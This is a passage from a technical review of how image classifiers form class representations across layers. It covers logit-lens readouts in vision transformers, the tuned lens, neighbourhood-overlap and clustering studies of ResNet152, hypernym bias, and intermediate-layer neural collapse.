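The object outlines in ImageNet-S made it possible to test object tokens and background tokens separately. Object tokens developed the class earlier and more strongly, but background tokens also scored high in the deeper blocks. In an image of a husky on snow, for example, the snow tokens would eventually score high for "husky" too.

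Vilas and colleagues then removed one group of tokens from the input of ViT-B/32 and measured the other.

| Tokens measured in the last block | All tokens present | Other group removed |
|---|---|---|
| On the object | 71.91% | 44.70% |
| On the background | 56.24% | 38.68% |

Each group does worse without the other, so the object tokens also benefit from the background. The 38.68% is more striking because the background tokens rank the correct class first in photographs from which the object is missing. Vilas and colleagues take this to mean that the class vectors include typical surroundings.

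That is a reasonable reading, but something else may also contribute. They removed the tokens after the network had added the position vectors, so the remaining tokens kept their original positions. The gap between them has roughly the shape of the object. On a seven-by-seven grid, this silhouette would be crude, but it might help distinguish a giraffe from a tortoise. Filling the gap with tokens from an unrelated photograph would test this.

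### How attention and feed-forward layers add the class

Writing a feed-forward layer as a sum makes it easier to see what it adds to a token:

feed-forward(x) = Σⱼ cⱼ·vⱼ, where cⱼ = g(x·kⱼ)

Here k_j is a key, a pattern that the layer compares with the token. The function g keeps large positive matches and shrinks most negative ones to near zero. The result, c_j, determines how much of the paired value vector v_j the layer adds to the stream. ViT-Base has 3,072 such pairs in every feed-forward layer.

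A value vector has as many numbers as the stream, so a researcher can multiply it by E to see which classes it promotes. In the toy example, the value vector (0.1, 0.45) gives dog a score of 0.35 and cat a score of 0.10. If its key matches with a strength of 2, it adds (0.2, 0.9) to the stream, the same update that gave dog the highest score.

Vilas and colleagues found recognisable groups of classes among these products. One value vector in the eleventh feed-forward layer of ViT-B/32 most strongly promotes racket, tennis ball, ping-pong ball, volleyball and croquet ball. Another promotes five breeds of dog. Some groups include a class that doesn't fit, such as catamaran with guinea pig, beaver, hare and hamster in ViT-B/16, or tray with strawberry, pineapple and banana in ViT-B/32.

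The keys are harder to interpret than the values. A language model takes in words and outputs words, often using the same matrix for both, so researchers can translate its keys and values into words. An image classifier takes in image patches and outputs classes, so researchers can use E to translate its values into classes, but not to find out what pattern a key detects.

Attention layers also have keys and values (768 pairs per layer in ViT-Base), but an attention layer compares its keys with all the tokens and weights the matches by attention. This means a token of plain snow can receive a value vector that promotes "husky" when a key matches a token on the dog's face.

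To compare the two kinds of layer, Vilas and colleagues scaled the class vectors and value vectors to length 1 and found the closest value vector in each layer for every class. In deeper blocks, both kinds of layer had closer matches than those in a model with random weights. The feed-forward layers had the closest matches, so their updates can point more directly at a class. They also have four times as many value vectors, which gives them a slight advantage in this comparison.

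A second measure used actual photographs. For each token, the paper took the five keys with the strongest matches and checked whether the paired value vectors had the correct class among their top five. Attention layers passed this test more often than feed-forward layers in the early blocks. Feed-forward layers peaked in the next-to-last blocks, and attention layers peaked in the last ones, generally at a higher rate. These two results are the basis for the paper's main account of the division of labour, in which attention makes weaker updates to more tokens and starts earlier, while feed-forward layers make strong updates near the end.

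Other measurements mostly agree. In early blocks, the top class in the stream usually matched neither the top class of the attention output nor that of the feed-forward output, so it came from a combination. In later blocks, it more often matched one of them. Matches with the feed-forward output were most common in block 11 of the 12-block models, and matches with the attention output were most common in the last block. This timing makes sense because what the feed-forward layer of block 11 adds to the image tokens can still reach the class token through the attention of block 12.

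Feed-forward updates also depended more on single key-value pairs than attention updates did. In the next-to-last feed-forward layers, at least one of the five most active value vectors had the same top class as the layer in 50% to 70% of cases. In attention layers, none of the five did in more than 70% of cases, except in the CIFAR-100 model.

Vilas and colleagues counted the tokens for which a layer's output had a higher logit for the correct class than its input did. For feed-forward layers, this count was below chance except near the end of the network. As the formula is written, it compares the input with the layer's output alone, before the two are added together. If a layer added 0.30 to a dog logit of 0.46, the logit would rise to 0.76, but the token would not be counted because 0.30 is less than 0.46. A low count therefore does not mean that the early feed-forward layers lowered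 the correct class's logit.

Much of this account does not apply to the averaging model. It made little use of key–value pairs, its value vectors did not form the same kinds of groups, and its feed-forward layers had the most influence in the last block. The last feed-forward layer acts on image tokens that go straight into the average, so its changes can still affect the classification. Vilas and colleagues suggest that the model spreads each class over many value vectors.

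In all the other models, key–value agreement in the next-to-last feed-forward layers was higher for correct classifications than for errors. This links the mechanism to performance only by correlation. The account would be stronger if removing the husky-promoting value vectors stopped the network from recognising huskies but not teapots.

### Gradient maps and a comparison with probes

An image token may point towards the right class and still have no effect on the label if the class token doesn't attend to it. To measure each image token's effect, Vilas and colleagues read the class token after a given block, computed the loss for a chosen class, and calculated how fast that loss would fall if the class token attended more to that image token. This gives a separate heatmap for each block and attention head. The loss can be computed for any class, so if the model labels an impala as an ibex,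 one map can show the evidence for impala and another the evidence for ibex.

To check the maps, they added them up over all blocks and heads, then removed tokens in order of importance. ViT-B/32 kept its accuracy, and sometimes improved, with up to 60% of the least important tokens removed. An established method scored one point better when the least important tokens were removed first, and two points better when the most important were removed first.

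Vilas and colleagues used the same test to compare the readout with linear probes. They trained a probe for every token position and layer of ViT-B/32, again with ten photographs per class, and ranked the tokens by how well the probes identified the correct class. In some inner layers, the probes were more accurate than the readout, but the probes' scores did not significantly predict which tokens mattered to the network's decision.

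This is good evidence that decoding a class from a token is different from using that token, but weaker evidence that the readout is better than probing. The probe ranking was compared with a ranking from the gradient maps, which include the attention between the class token and each image token. The probe scores don't include that attention. A fairer comparison would rank tokens by their plain readout scores, or compute gradients through the probes as well.

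### Different coordinates in different layers

The main objection to the readout is that training fits E to the final state, while earlier layers may represent the class in other directions. A high readout means that the state already points towards the class vector, but a low one could mean either that the class is absent or that it is represented in a direction E doesn't capture. *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models* (2025) draws the same distinction between the logit lens and probes.

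A low readout can be misleading, as a classifier from particle physics shows. The network in *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) sorts sprays of particles into two types. It has four attention layers for the particles, followed by two blocks that collect the result in a class token. The readout showed almost no difference between the two types throughout the four particle layers. The paper calls it premature to conclude from this that the network made its entire decision in the next block, because the particle layers might hold the information in a form that the final classifier cannot use.

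For image tokens, the directions can be reversed. Schaffer and colleagues applied the readout to dozens of pretrained models and compared the correct class's average logit on the object with its average on the background. For class-token models, they used the layer before the last, where training still affects the image tokens. In ViT-B/16, the object scored higher in 98.4% of photographs, and results were similar for ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/16. These findings agree with those of Vilas and colleagues.

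But in DeiT-S, a vision transformer trained with a different recipe, the object scored higher in only 1.4% of photographs. A map of the husky logit would normally be brighter on the background than on the husky. In the larger DeiT-B, from the same family, the object scored higher in 92.2% of photographs. The figure was 6.4% for a version of ViT-B/16 trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, which favours weights that can change slightly without harming performance. The models with this reversal were good classifiers, so poor performance does not explain it.

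The attention layer multiplies an image token's state by learned matrices before passing it to the class token. If those matrices reverse its direction, an object token that points away from the husky vector will push the class token towards it. Schaffer and colleagues proved that a small one-layer transformer can carry out the best possible classification rule with infinitely many sets of weights, and that the object scores higher than the background under some of these sets and lower under others.

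The results of Vilas and colleagues on object and background tokens therefore apply to the models they tested and shouldn't be assumed to hold for others. A readout of image tokens in another network can first be checked against photographs with outlined objects. The class token is safer to read near the end of the network, where its state is close to the one E receives, though even there it may align with the class vector only in the final blocks.

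### Learned translators

Belrose and colleagues tried to answer the objection by learning a translation for each layer. Their tuned lens multiplies the state by a matrix A_b and adds a vector c_b before the usual normalisation and output matrix:

logits after block b = E·norm(A_b·x_b + c_b)

The vector c_b accounts for the average contribution of the remaining blocks, which the plain readout treats as zero. The matrix A_b accounts for changes of direction in those blocks. Suppose a later block in the toy network flips the sign of the second number. The plain readout of the state (0.7, −1.0) favors cat, with a score of 0.70 for cat and −0.04 for dog. A translator that applies the same flip changes the state to (0.7, 1.0), and dog then leads with 1.16.

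Training the translators minimises the difference between the translated prediction and the network's own final prediction, without using labels. If the network classifies a husky as a malamute, the translator learns to predict malamute too. Training therefore doesn't encourage the translator to extract information about huskies that the network fails to use.

On language models, the tuned lens was a large improvement over the plain readout, with much less bias and better predictions of the text. The plain readout of GPT-Neo, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, consistently favoured certain words, and at most layers its average predictions were 4 to 5 bits away from the final layer's. By comparison, the gap between a small and a large model from another family was 0.0068 bits. In two other models, the plain readout's top word was often just the input word in more than half the layers.

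Belrose and colleagues also tested whether their lens relied on the same information as the network. They found the directions with the most influence on the lens, erased them from the network's state, and measured the change in the network's output. At layer 18 of a 410-million-parameter language model, the directions' influence on the lens and their influence on the network had a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction had a large influence on the lens but little on the network, a mismatch that would be a concern with a probe.

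However, adding the translator loses part of the plain readout's appeal. The plain readout tests whether the state already points towards the class vector, while the translated one tests whether some learned transformation can make it do so, which is closer to decoding. With only ten classes, if the class vectors are linearly independent, E·A_b can equal any matrix with ten rows, so apart from the normalisation the tuned lens is a linear probe trained on the network's predictions. With a thousand classes and a state of 768 numbers, some constraint remains, because E can produce only some sets of logits.

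*Understanding AI from the Inside* raises a related worry that a translator trained to match the final output may skip the steps in between. It might translate an early sign of fur directly into "husky" because fur usually leads to that output.

There is little evidence on images. Belrose and colleagues tested translators only on language models, although they expected the method to work elsewhere. *LatentLens* (2026) tried it on visual tokens inside language models that accept images. Translators raised the share of interpretable tokens by 1.8 points in one pairing of language model and image encoder, and lowered it in the other three. In one pairing they helped in early layers, but the share fell by 31 to 44 points in layers 24 to 31. These networks produce words rather than class labels, so the result may not apply to image classifiers, but it is a reason not to assume that translators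 solve the problem for images.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a newer alternative for language models, called the Jacobian lens. It estimates how a small change in the earlier state would change the final state, averages this over many inputs, and uses the resulting matrix as the translator. In the network that flips the second number, the matrix would include the flip, since increasing that number early on decreases it at the end. The matrix is calculated from the remaining layers themselves, not fitted to their predictions. Because it is an average over inputs, its translation can still be wrong for a particular photograph.

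### What carries over to convolutional networks

In ResNet-50, E fits only the last stage (blocks 14 to 16), where the readout works much as it does in a vision transformer. Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017) found in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference* that residual networks tend to learn new representations in their earlier layers and refine existing ones in the higher layers. Refinement should change the coordinates less, which gives some reason to expect sensible results in the last stage.

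After the last block, a convolutional readout is actually on firmer ground than one from image tokens. ResNet-50 averages the 49 positions and then applies E, and since both steps are linear, their order makes no difference:

E·(average of the 49 vectors) = average of the 49 products E·x

A researcher can therefore compute a husky logit at each position, and the average of the 49 values equals the network's husky logit, apart from the constant. High values at the positions on the dog's head show how much those positions contributed to the final score. In a class-token transformer, a husky logit computed from an image token may not reflect that token's contribution. Schaffer and colleagues cite the well-known agreement between late convolutional maps and the predicted class as one reason people expected the same of vision transformers.

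By the last stage, each position has taken in information from a large part of the photograph, so a high value at the dog's head may come from pixels elsewhere. The equation doesn't hold for blocks 14 and 15, because the blocks after them change their output and set negative values to zero.

A trained translator could turn the narrower third stage's 1,024 numbers into 2,048, so that E can be applied to them. ResNet-50 has no final normalisation, and its thousand class vectors can be linearly independent in 2,048 dimensions. If they are, E times the translator can equal any 1,000 × 1,024 matrix, so the translated readout is just a linear probe trained on the network's predictions instead of the labels.

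One could also keep the network's own connections between stages, which already change the number of channels, and set to zero only what the remaining blocks add. This would be the closest equivalent of the plain readout. But those connections were trained together with the blocks, so without the blocks' additions the later stages could receive states unlike any they normally process.

The findings about attention apply even less to ResNet-50, which has no attention layers or class token. It therefore has no direct counterpart to the early, widespread updates from attention and the strong, late ones from feed-forward layers. A researcher can still split the change in a logit between two blocks of the last stage, as in the toy example, as long as the split includes the effect of setting negative values to zero.

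## Does a category appear gradually or suddenly, and do broad categories come first?

Linear probes usually become more accurate at a steady rate through a network, so by that measure a category seems to form gradually. The change looks more sudden when researchers measure which images lie close together. In the convolutional network that Doimo and colleagues studied most closely, images of the same class stayed scattered until about the last ten of its 152 layers.

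### Counting neighbours

Neighbourhood overlap can compare a layer with another layer as well as with the class labels. Let Nₗ(i) be the k images closest to image i in layer l. The overlap between layers l and m is the average share of neighbours that the two layers have in common:

overlap(l, m) = (1/N) Σᵢ |Nₗ(i) ∩ Nₘ(i)| / k

If 3 of a husky image's 30 nearest neighbours are also huskies, its overlap with the labels is 3/30 = 0.10. That is low, but far above the 0.003 or so expected if the neighbours were drawn at random from 300 equally large classes.

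Their main network was ResNet152, a deeper relative of ResNet-50. It has 50 blocks in four stages. At layer 142, where the third stage ends, the average overlap with the labels was only 0.10. It rose to 0.72 by the end of the last stage, which has just three blocks.

The overlap between successive layers shows how quickly the neighbours changed. The first layer replaced about 80% of them. From there to layer 142, each step replaced about 5%, and it took 20 to 30 layers to replace half. The step after layer 142 replaced 45%.

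The architecture may cause part of that jump, because the block after layer 142 shrinks the grid and doubles the number of channels. Neighbours also changed noticeably at the earlier stage boundaries, but those changes did not bring images of the same class together. A change of grid therefore can't be the whole explanation.

Doimo and colleagues found the same late rise in other ResNets and in VGG networks, which are convolutional networks without residual connections. Doimo's doctoral thesis, *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025), extended the comparison to ten networks. The rise tended to be steeper and closer to the output in the deeper ones.

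The overlap rose more gradually on easier tasks. When ResNet152 learned the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the overlap started to rise around layer 34. For handwritten digits, the overlap was already 0.78 in the raw pixels. Doimo and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's many levels of categories take more steps to separate. So whether the change is sudden and late seems to depend on the task as well as the network.

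### Finding groups without the labels

Overlap describes the surroundings of one image at a time. To see how all 90,000 images were arranged, Doimo and colleagues looked for density peaks, which are regions where images are packed more tightly than in the space around them. The method has four steps:

1. Estimate the density around each image from the distance r to its k-th nearest neighbour. The estimate is ρ = k / (N·ω·r^d), where d is the number of independent directions in which the images vary locally and ω is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions.
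2. Find the maxima. An image is a maximum if its density is higher than that of all its k nearest neighbours and it is not among the k nearest neighbours of any denser image.
3. Assign every other image to the same peak as its nearest neighbour of higher density. Following these links from image to image always leads uphill to a maximum.
4. Merge peaks that are not statistically distinct. Two peaks meet at a saddle, the densest point on the border between them. They merge if log ρ(peak) − log ρ(saddle) < 2Z·√((4k + 2) / (k(k + 1))).

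Z sets how much confidence the method requires to keep two peaks separate. With k = 30 and Z = 1.6, the value in the thesis, the right-hand side is about 1.16, so a peak stays separate only if it is at least 3.2 times as dense as the saddle.

Doimo and colleagues used the labels only afterwards, to check what the peaks contain. They used the adjusted Rand index, which counts how often a pair of images is either together in both the peaks and the labels or separate in both. The index is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a match no better than chance.

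At the input, most images fell into two large groups, roughly light and dark. This grouping would put a husky in snow with a white teapot. By layer 34, the network had removed the grouping, and there was only one peak. A few very simple images, mostly dots or blobs on a plain background, had become neighbours of almost every other image. One was among the 30 nearest neighbours of 75,663 images.

By layer 97 there were again two main peaks, one mostly of animals and one mostly of artifacts. They still held 97% of the images at layer 142, then broke up. The table combines the contents of the peaks with figures from the thesis.

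| Layer | Overlap with the 300 classes | Adjusted Rand index for the 300 classes | What the peaks contained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 142 | 0.10 | 0 | mostly animals; mostly artifacts |
| 145 | 0.2 | 0.02 | small groups of similar classes, such as Samoyed, keeshond and chow, or beach wagon, convertible and minivan |
| 148 | 0.5 | 0.12 | groups such as birds, insects, ships and buildings; some single classes, such as iPod and piggy bank |
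| 151 | 0.7 | 0.4 | many single classes |
| 153 (output) | 0.83 | 0.6 | about one peak for each class |

Images became close neighbours of others in their class before the peaks matched the classes. At layer 148, half of an average image's neighbours belonged to its class, but the peaks still matched the classes poorly. In VGG19, this difference remained at the output, where the overlap was 0.80 and the index only 0.33, because well over half of the images were in large peaks that contained several classes. Two measures of clustering can therefore give different answers about when a category has formed.

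The broad groups remained after the peaks split. Doimo and colleagues built a tree of the output layer's peaks, joining those with the densest saddles between them first. The tree separated mammals from other animals, then groups such as dogs, birds and reptiles, and it placed similar breeds of dog closest together. The index for animals and artifacts fell from 0.22 to 0 after layer 142, but any split of a broad group lowers it, even a split into peaks that contain only animals.

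### Why linear probes look more gradual

Doimo also trained linear probes on ResNet152, using 75,000 of the same images for training and the other 15,000 for testing. Accuracy rose almost in a straight line with depth. It levelled off around layer 124 for distinguishing animals from objects, but reached its maximum for the 300 classes only after layer 151. A weighted sum of the activations could identify many of the images long before most classes had peaks of their own.

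In the earlier example of dogs and cats, differences in brightness kept distance measures from detecting the class, though a probe could still detect it. Many small irrelevant differences can have the same effect. Suppose a layer outputs 1,000 numbers for each image. The first averages +s for huskies and −s for teapots, and the other 999 are unrelated to the class. Every number varies randomly from image to image, with a standard deviation of 1.

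| s | Accuracy of the best linear probe | Average squared distance between two huskies | Average squared distance between a husky and a teapot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 2,000 | 2,004 |
| 2 | 98% | 2,000 | 2,016 |
| 10 | almost 100% | 2,000 | 2,400 |

Individual squared distances vary by about 90 around these averages. When s is 2, the probe is nearly perfect, but the averages differ by only 16, which hardly affects which images are close, so a husky still has many teapots among its neighbours. When s is 10, nearly all its neighbours are huskies. If s grew steadily from layer to layer, the probe would improve first and the neighbourhoods would become sorted later, without any sudden change inside the network.

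Doimo and colleagues have direct evidence that the sharpness of the change depends on the scale of the measurement. They compared each layer of ResNet152 with the output using centred kernel alignment, which measures how similarly two layers arrange a set of images. Similarity to the output rose steadily from the early layers when the measure reflected the large-scale arrangement, but rose late when it reflected close neighbours. The late rise became sharper as they narrowed the measure to the nearest images. The late jump in neighbourhood overlap was also hard to see when they raised k, the number of neighbours counted, from 30 to 300, which is the number of images in a class.

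The probes and the clustering in the thesis also used different inputs. Doimo averaged each channel over the grid before training the probes on ResNet152, but clustered the whole grid, which at layer 142 has 14 × 14 × 1,024 = 200,704 numbers per image. Two photographs with similar huskies, one on the left and one on the right, could be far apart on the full grid and close together after averaging. The network's own averaging step near the output changes many of the neighbours, with only 31% staying the same according to the thesis, or 61% according to the earlier paper. Some of the gap between the two curves may therefore come from the averaging, and clustering the averaged activations at every layer would show how much.

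### Vision transformers

The thesis repeats the analysis on a vision transformer with 24 blocks, using only the class token. The overlap with the labels rose more gradually than in ResNet152. It was about 0.4 by block 12, stayed near 0.58 between blocks 15 and 19, and ended at 0.75. Linear probes suggest that the change is gradual in larger transformers too. In *DINOv3* (2025), their accuracy on ImageNet improved smoothly over the layers of a model with 7 billion parameters.

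Broad groups came first here as well, but less neatly. After block 7, two clusters of about 7,000 and 11,000 images split off, with animals making up 80% of one and 90% of the other. Another 40,000 images stayed in a cluster that mixed animals and objects. The adjusted Rand index for animals and objects peaked at only about 0.11, half its highest value in ResNet152. The index for the 300 classes started to grow around block 13, although a few peaks dominated by a single class had appeared earlier. Probe accuracy levelled off in the same order, around block 11 for animals against objects and around block 18 for the 300 classes.

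Doimo suggests that peaks appear earlier in the transformer partly because its activations vary in fewer independent directions, which makes it easier for peaks to pass the statistical test. The gradual rise in overlap is better evidence of a real difference because it doesn't depend on that test. But the transformer's figures come from a single token of 1,024 numbers, while ResNet152's come from a full grid, so the contrast might shrink if both were pooled the same way.

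iGPT, a transformer trained without labels to generate images, behaved very differently. The overlap with the ImageNet classes rose to 0.35 around layer 20, then fell to 0 by the last layer. AlexNet, an early eight-layer classifier, reached 0.37 at its output. Images of the same class can evidently become neighbours in a network trained without class labels, but nothing in iGPT's training kept them together up to the last layer.

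### Whether each image passes through the broad group

The peaks describe the whole collection of images, and a single image of a husky may not follow the same route. At layer 142 of ResNet152, the index for animals and artifacts was 0.22. If the two peaks were equal in size and equally mixed, this would mean that only about 73% of images were in the peak dominated by their own kind.

The thesis reports that where VGG19's broad groups were clearest, one cluster had 29,480 images, 70% of them animals, and the other had 42,225, 57% of them objects. Roughly 27,000 of these 71,705 images, or 38%, were in the cluster made up mostly of the other kind. Many of them must still have ended up near their own class, since the overlap at the output was 0.80. So an animal photograph can apparently end up near its class without first being grouped with other animals.

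Individual images also differ widely from the average overlap. At layer 142 of ResNet152, most images had almost no neighbours of their own class, but a few already had many. At layer 151, some images had neighbours almost entirely from their own class, while others still had almost none. Images seem to switch at different depths rather than all moving together, although separate snapshots of two layers can't show how any one image changed between them.

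One could record, for each image, the layer at which most of its neighbours first belong to its broad group and the layer at which most first belong to its class. But the broad group can never come second by this measure, because a neighbourhood made up mostly of huskies is also made up mostly of animals. With only two broad groups of similar size, about half the neighbours would also match the image's group by chance.

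### Broad and narrow labels in probe studies

Probes have the same built-in bias, since a photograph correctly labeled "husky" has also been identified as an animal. *Hypernym Bias* (Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin, 2025) controlled for this by dividing the thousand ImageNet classes into 522 artifacts, 398 animals and 80 others, then comparing these groups with three random groups of the same sizes. A trained ResNet-50 chose the right class for 79% of photographs. Its predicted class was in the right group for 97.7% of photographs with the real groups and 87.6% with the random ones. The ten-point difference shows that its mistakes mostly stayed within the broad category.

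ResNet-50 also learned the real groups much earlier in training, reaching 95% of its best accuracy on them after 6 passes through the training data, compared with 64 for the random groups. Malashin and colleagues then tested whether early layers handle the broad categories that the network learns early in training. They trained probes on ten images per class and found that no middle layer matched the top layer on the broad groups in ResNet-18, ResNet-50 or ViT-B/16. In ResNet-18, probes placed after each of the four stages identified the broad group correctly 73.2%, 79.6%, 87.7% and 95.5% of the time.

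These figures show that ResNet-18 doesn't finish forming the broad categories before it starts on the narrow ones, but the broad categories could still be closer to their final accuracy at a given depth. Always answering "artifact" would be right 52.2% of the time. By the end of the second stage, the broad probes had made 63% of the improvement from that baseline to their final-stage accuracy. At the same point in ResNet-50, the probes that Alain and Bengio trained on the thousand classes had reached only about a third of their final accuracy. The networks and probes differ, so the comparison is rough, but it agrees with Doimo's finding that the broad probes level off first.

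An earlier study, *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?*, made the stronger claim that features in early layers could separate broad groups almost as well as the output layer. The evidence was mainly coloured displays of how well each layer recognised each group. The main example was AlexNet, where an "early" layer may already be a third of the way through the network. The layer-by-layer accuracies from Malashin and colleagues are better evidence on this point.

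The 2017 study also found that categories don't always appear in the same order. In GoogLeNet, a deeper convolutional network, a linear classifier on middle layers recognised simple classes such as "ping-pong ball" and "horizontal bar" better than the output layer did. A narrow class with a distinctive appearance may be easier to identify than a broad one whose members look very different from each other. For instance, the study found no neurons that responded consistently to "devices" as a group.

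Individual features further complicate the order in which categories appear. *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Olson, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) found that most sparse features at layer 24 of a 40-layer DINOv2 model responded either to a single class or to many unrelated ones. Features for coherent broad groups, such as whales, became more common only in later layers.

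Training can impose a broad-first order. *HCL-FF* (2026) describes a network trained on CIFAR-10 with broad targets for its early layers and finer ones for its later layers. The early layers did well on the broadest groups and poorly on single classes. In two comparison networks, where every layer was trained on the ten classes from the start, the early layers could be more accurate on single classes but were worse on the broad groups. Ordinary classifiers receive a training signal only at the output, so neither result applies directly to them, but the contrast shows that stacking layers doesn't necessarily produce a broad-first order.

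The training labels also affect whether broad groups separate in a network's activations. Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, derived four broad groups from the activations of an AlexNet trained on the thousand classes. When they plotted 50,000 images along the two directions of greatest variation in its first fully connected layer, the four groups overlapped. They then trained a similar network from scratch on just those four labels, and the groups occupied separate regions of the plot. The first network's activations contained the information needed to define the groups, but its training did not require it to separate them.

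## What do the last layers do once the classes can be separated?

In the ResNet152 that Doimo studied, a probe's accuracy at telling animals from objects levelled off almost thirty layers before the output. Once a weighted sum of the activations separates two classes, later layers can add little to a probe's score, but they can still bring the images of each class closer together and move the classes further apart.

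### Variation within classes and between them

Call a layer's activations for one image h, the average of h over one class μ_c, and the average of all the class means μ_G. Two covariance matrices then describe the layer:

Σ_W = average over images of (h − μ_c)(h − μ_c)ᵀ

Σ_B = average over classes of (μ_c − μ_G)(μ_c − μ_G)ᵀ

The within-class covariance Σ_W is small when every image lies near its own class mean. The between-class covariance Σ_B is large when the class means lie far apart. The simplest way to combine them, which Gawade, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed Form Depth-Width Law for Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks*, adopt, is to divide one total variance by the other:

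trace ratio = Tr(Σ_W) / Tr(Σ_B)

He and Su (2022), in *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning*, instead use a measure they call separation fuzziness:

D = Tr(Σ_W·Σ_B⁺)

Here Σ_B⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of Σ_B, which inverts Σ_B only in the directions where the class means differ, so D compares the two kinds of variation only in those directions.

Suppose a layer outputs two numbers for each photograph. The outputs are (2, 4), (4, 4), (2, −4) and (4, −4) for four huskies, and (−2, 4), (−4, 4), (−2, −4) and (−4, −4) for four teapots. The class means are (3, 0) and (−3, 0), so the between-class variance is 9 in the first number and 0 in the second. The variance within each class is 1 in the first number and 16 in the second. A later layer divides the second number by 8.

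| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the best linear probe | 100% | 100% |
| Trace ratio | (1 + 16) / 9 = 1.89 | (1 + 0.25) / 9 = 0.14 |
| D | 1/9 = 0.11 | 1/9 = 0.11 |
| Three nearest neighbours of the first husky | one husky, two teapots | three huskies |

The probe and D show no change, because the second number never helped to distinguish huskies from teapots. The trace ratio and the neighbours change a lot. This difference between measures may explain some of the disagreement about what late layers do.

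### Neural collapse at the last layer

Researchers often keep training a network after it classifies all its training images correctly. In 2020, Papyan, Han and Donoho found that the vectors entering the output matrix then approach a simple arrangement, which they named neural collapse. It has four parts:

- Within-class variation shrinks towards zero, so all the training huskies end up at nearly the same point.
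- The class means move to equal distances from μ_G, with the angles between them equal and as large as possible. With C classes, the cosine of each angle is −1/(C − 1).
- Each class vector points in the same direction as its class mean, measured from μ_G.
- The network's answer becomes the class whose mean is nearest.

In full neural collapse, the angle between any two class means, measured from the mean of all classes, is about 96 degrees for ten classes and barely over 90 for a thousand. Huskies are then exactly as far from malamutes as from teapots. ResNet152 had not fully collapsed on ImageNet, since its output layer still placed similar dog breeds closest together.

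Neural collapse on the training images does not show that a network will recognise new ones. Galanti, Galanti and Ben-Shaul (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias Towards Depth Minimization in Deep Neural Networks*, cite earlier evidence that neural collapse occurs even when the training labels are random.

### Collapse in middle layers

The fourth part is the easiest to check in earlier layers. A researcher computes the class means in a layer, assigns each image to the nearest one, and counts how often the result differs from the network's final prediction. Ben-Shaul and Dekel (2022), in *Nearest Class-Center Simplification through Intermediate Layers*, did this for ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 on small image datasets, and found fewer mismatches in deeper layers on both training and test images. They also added a training penalty that pulls middle-layer activations towards their class means. On STL-10,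 which has ten classes, this raised test accuracy from 54.1% to 56.7%, but they chose the penalty's strength using the test images, so the real gain is probably smaller.

Galanti and colleagues define a network's effective depth as the first layer at which the nearest class mean gives the right label for nearly all training images. When they trained deeper networks on the same data, the effective depth eventually stopped growing, so any further layers received images that were already separated. The effective depth increased when more of the training labels were random.

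Parker, Onal and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks*, measured the other parts too. They trained a six-layer fully connected network, VGG11 and ResNet18 on five datasets of small images: MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers), FashionMNIST (clothing), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They used only training images, and measured within-class variation as D divided by the number of classes.

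In most of these networks, within-class variation fell steadily through the shallower layers and then levelled off. The angles between class means kept growing toward their maximum through the deeper layers. The nearest class mean therefore kept improving as a predictor after within-class variation stopped falling. It matched the network's output before the last layers for the digits and house numbers, but only in the final layers for CIFAR-100.

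### Early tightening or late tightening

In these results, most of the tightening happened early, whereas in Doimo's ResNet152 it came late. The dataset explains part of the difference. Four of the five datasets that Parker and colleagues used have only ten classes, and Doimo and colleagues also found an earlier rise on one of them, CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, the hardest of the five, Parker and colleagues found no early tightening. Within-class variation was noisy across layers, and training did not reduce it much.

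The choice of network probably matters less. Both groups studied VGG networks and ResNets, although Parker and colleagues used much shallower ones, and in Doimo's thesis the late rise was less steep in shallower networks. The use of training images can't explain the gap on its own either, because Doimo and colleagues must have used them too. They used 300 images per class, and ImageNet-1k has only 150 validation and test photographs per class, so at least half must have come from the training set.

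As the husky and teapot example illustrates, neighbourhood overlap depends on every direction, while D depends only on those in which the class means differ. With ten classes, there are at most nine such directions. A network could finish reducing the spread within each class along those directions early, and only later reduce it along the thousands of others that keep the neighbourhoods mixed. Computing both measures on one network would show how much of the disagreement this explains.

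D divides by the variance between class means, so a direction in which the means barely differ can dominate the total. With a hundred classes, this can happen in up to 99 directions, which might be one reason for the noise on CIFAR-100.

### Equal progress at every layer

He and Su propose that each layer of a trained network reduces D by roughly the same factor. If D₀ is the fuzziness of the raw images and ρ is a number between 0 and 1, the fuzziness after layer l is

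D_l ≈ ρˡ·D₀

In their main experiments, they trained fully connected networks of 4, 8 and 20 layers on 1,000 FashionMNIST images, each shrunk to 10 by 10 pixels. The logarithm of D fell almost linearly with depth, with correlations between −0.997 and −1.000. In one 20-layer network, ρ was 0.818, so D halved about every three and a half layers and ended at about 2% of its starting value.

The pattern develops gradually during training. Before training, D may rise with depth. The earlier layers improve first, and then the later ones catch up. In the 20-layer network, the straight line had appeared after 100 passes through the training data, but D in the last layer kept falling until after 400.

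He and Su also found the pattern in modified versions of AlexNet and VGG. It held from block to block in small residual networks and in DenseNet161, another convolutional design. It was weaker in ResNet18, and it disappeared when they removed batch normalisation, a step that rescales each layer's activations during training. It did not appear in the language model BERT.

The correlations are weaker evidence for the law than they appear. He and Su trained each network with five or seven learning rates and kept the one that matched the law best. Curves that fall fairly steadily also tend to give a high correlation. When they trained the two halves of a 20-layer network separately, the correlation was still −0.971, even though they count that network as not following the law.

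The same experiment shows that the law concerns how a network fits its training images. Both 20-layer networks classified all their CIFAR-10 training images correctly. On new images, the network that followed the law was right 23.9% of the time and the other 19.7%, compared with 10% for guessing. The scores were poor because the images were tiny and the training set had only 1,000 of them, but equal progress through the layers evidently didn't make the network that followed the law good at recognising new images.

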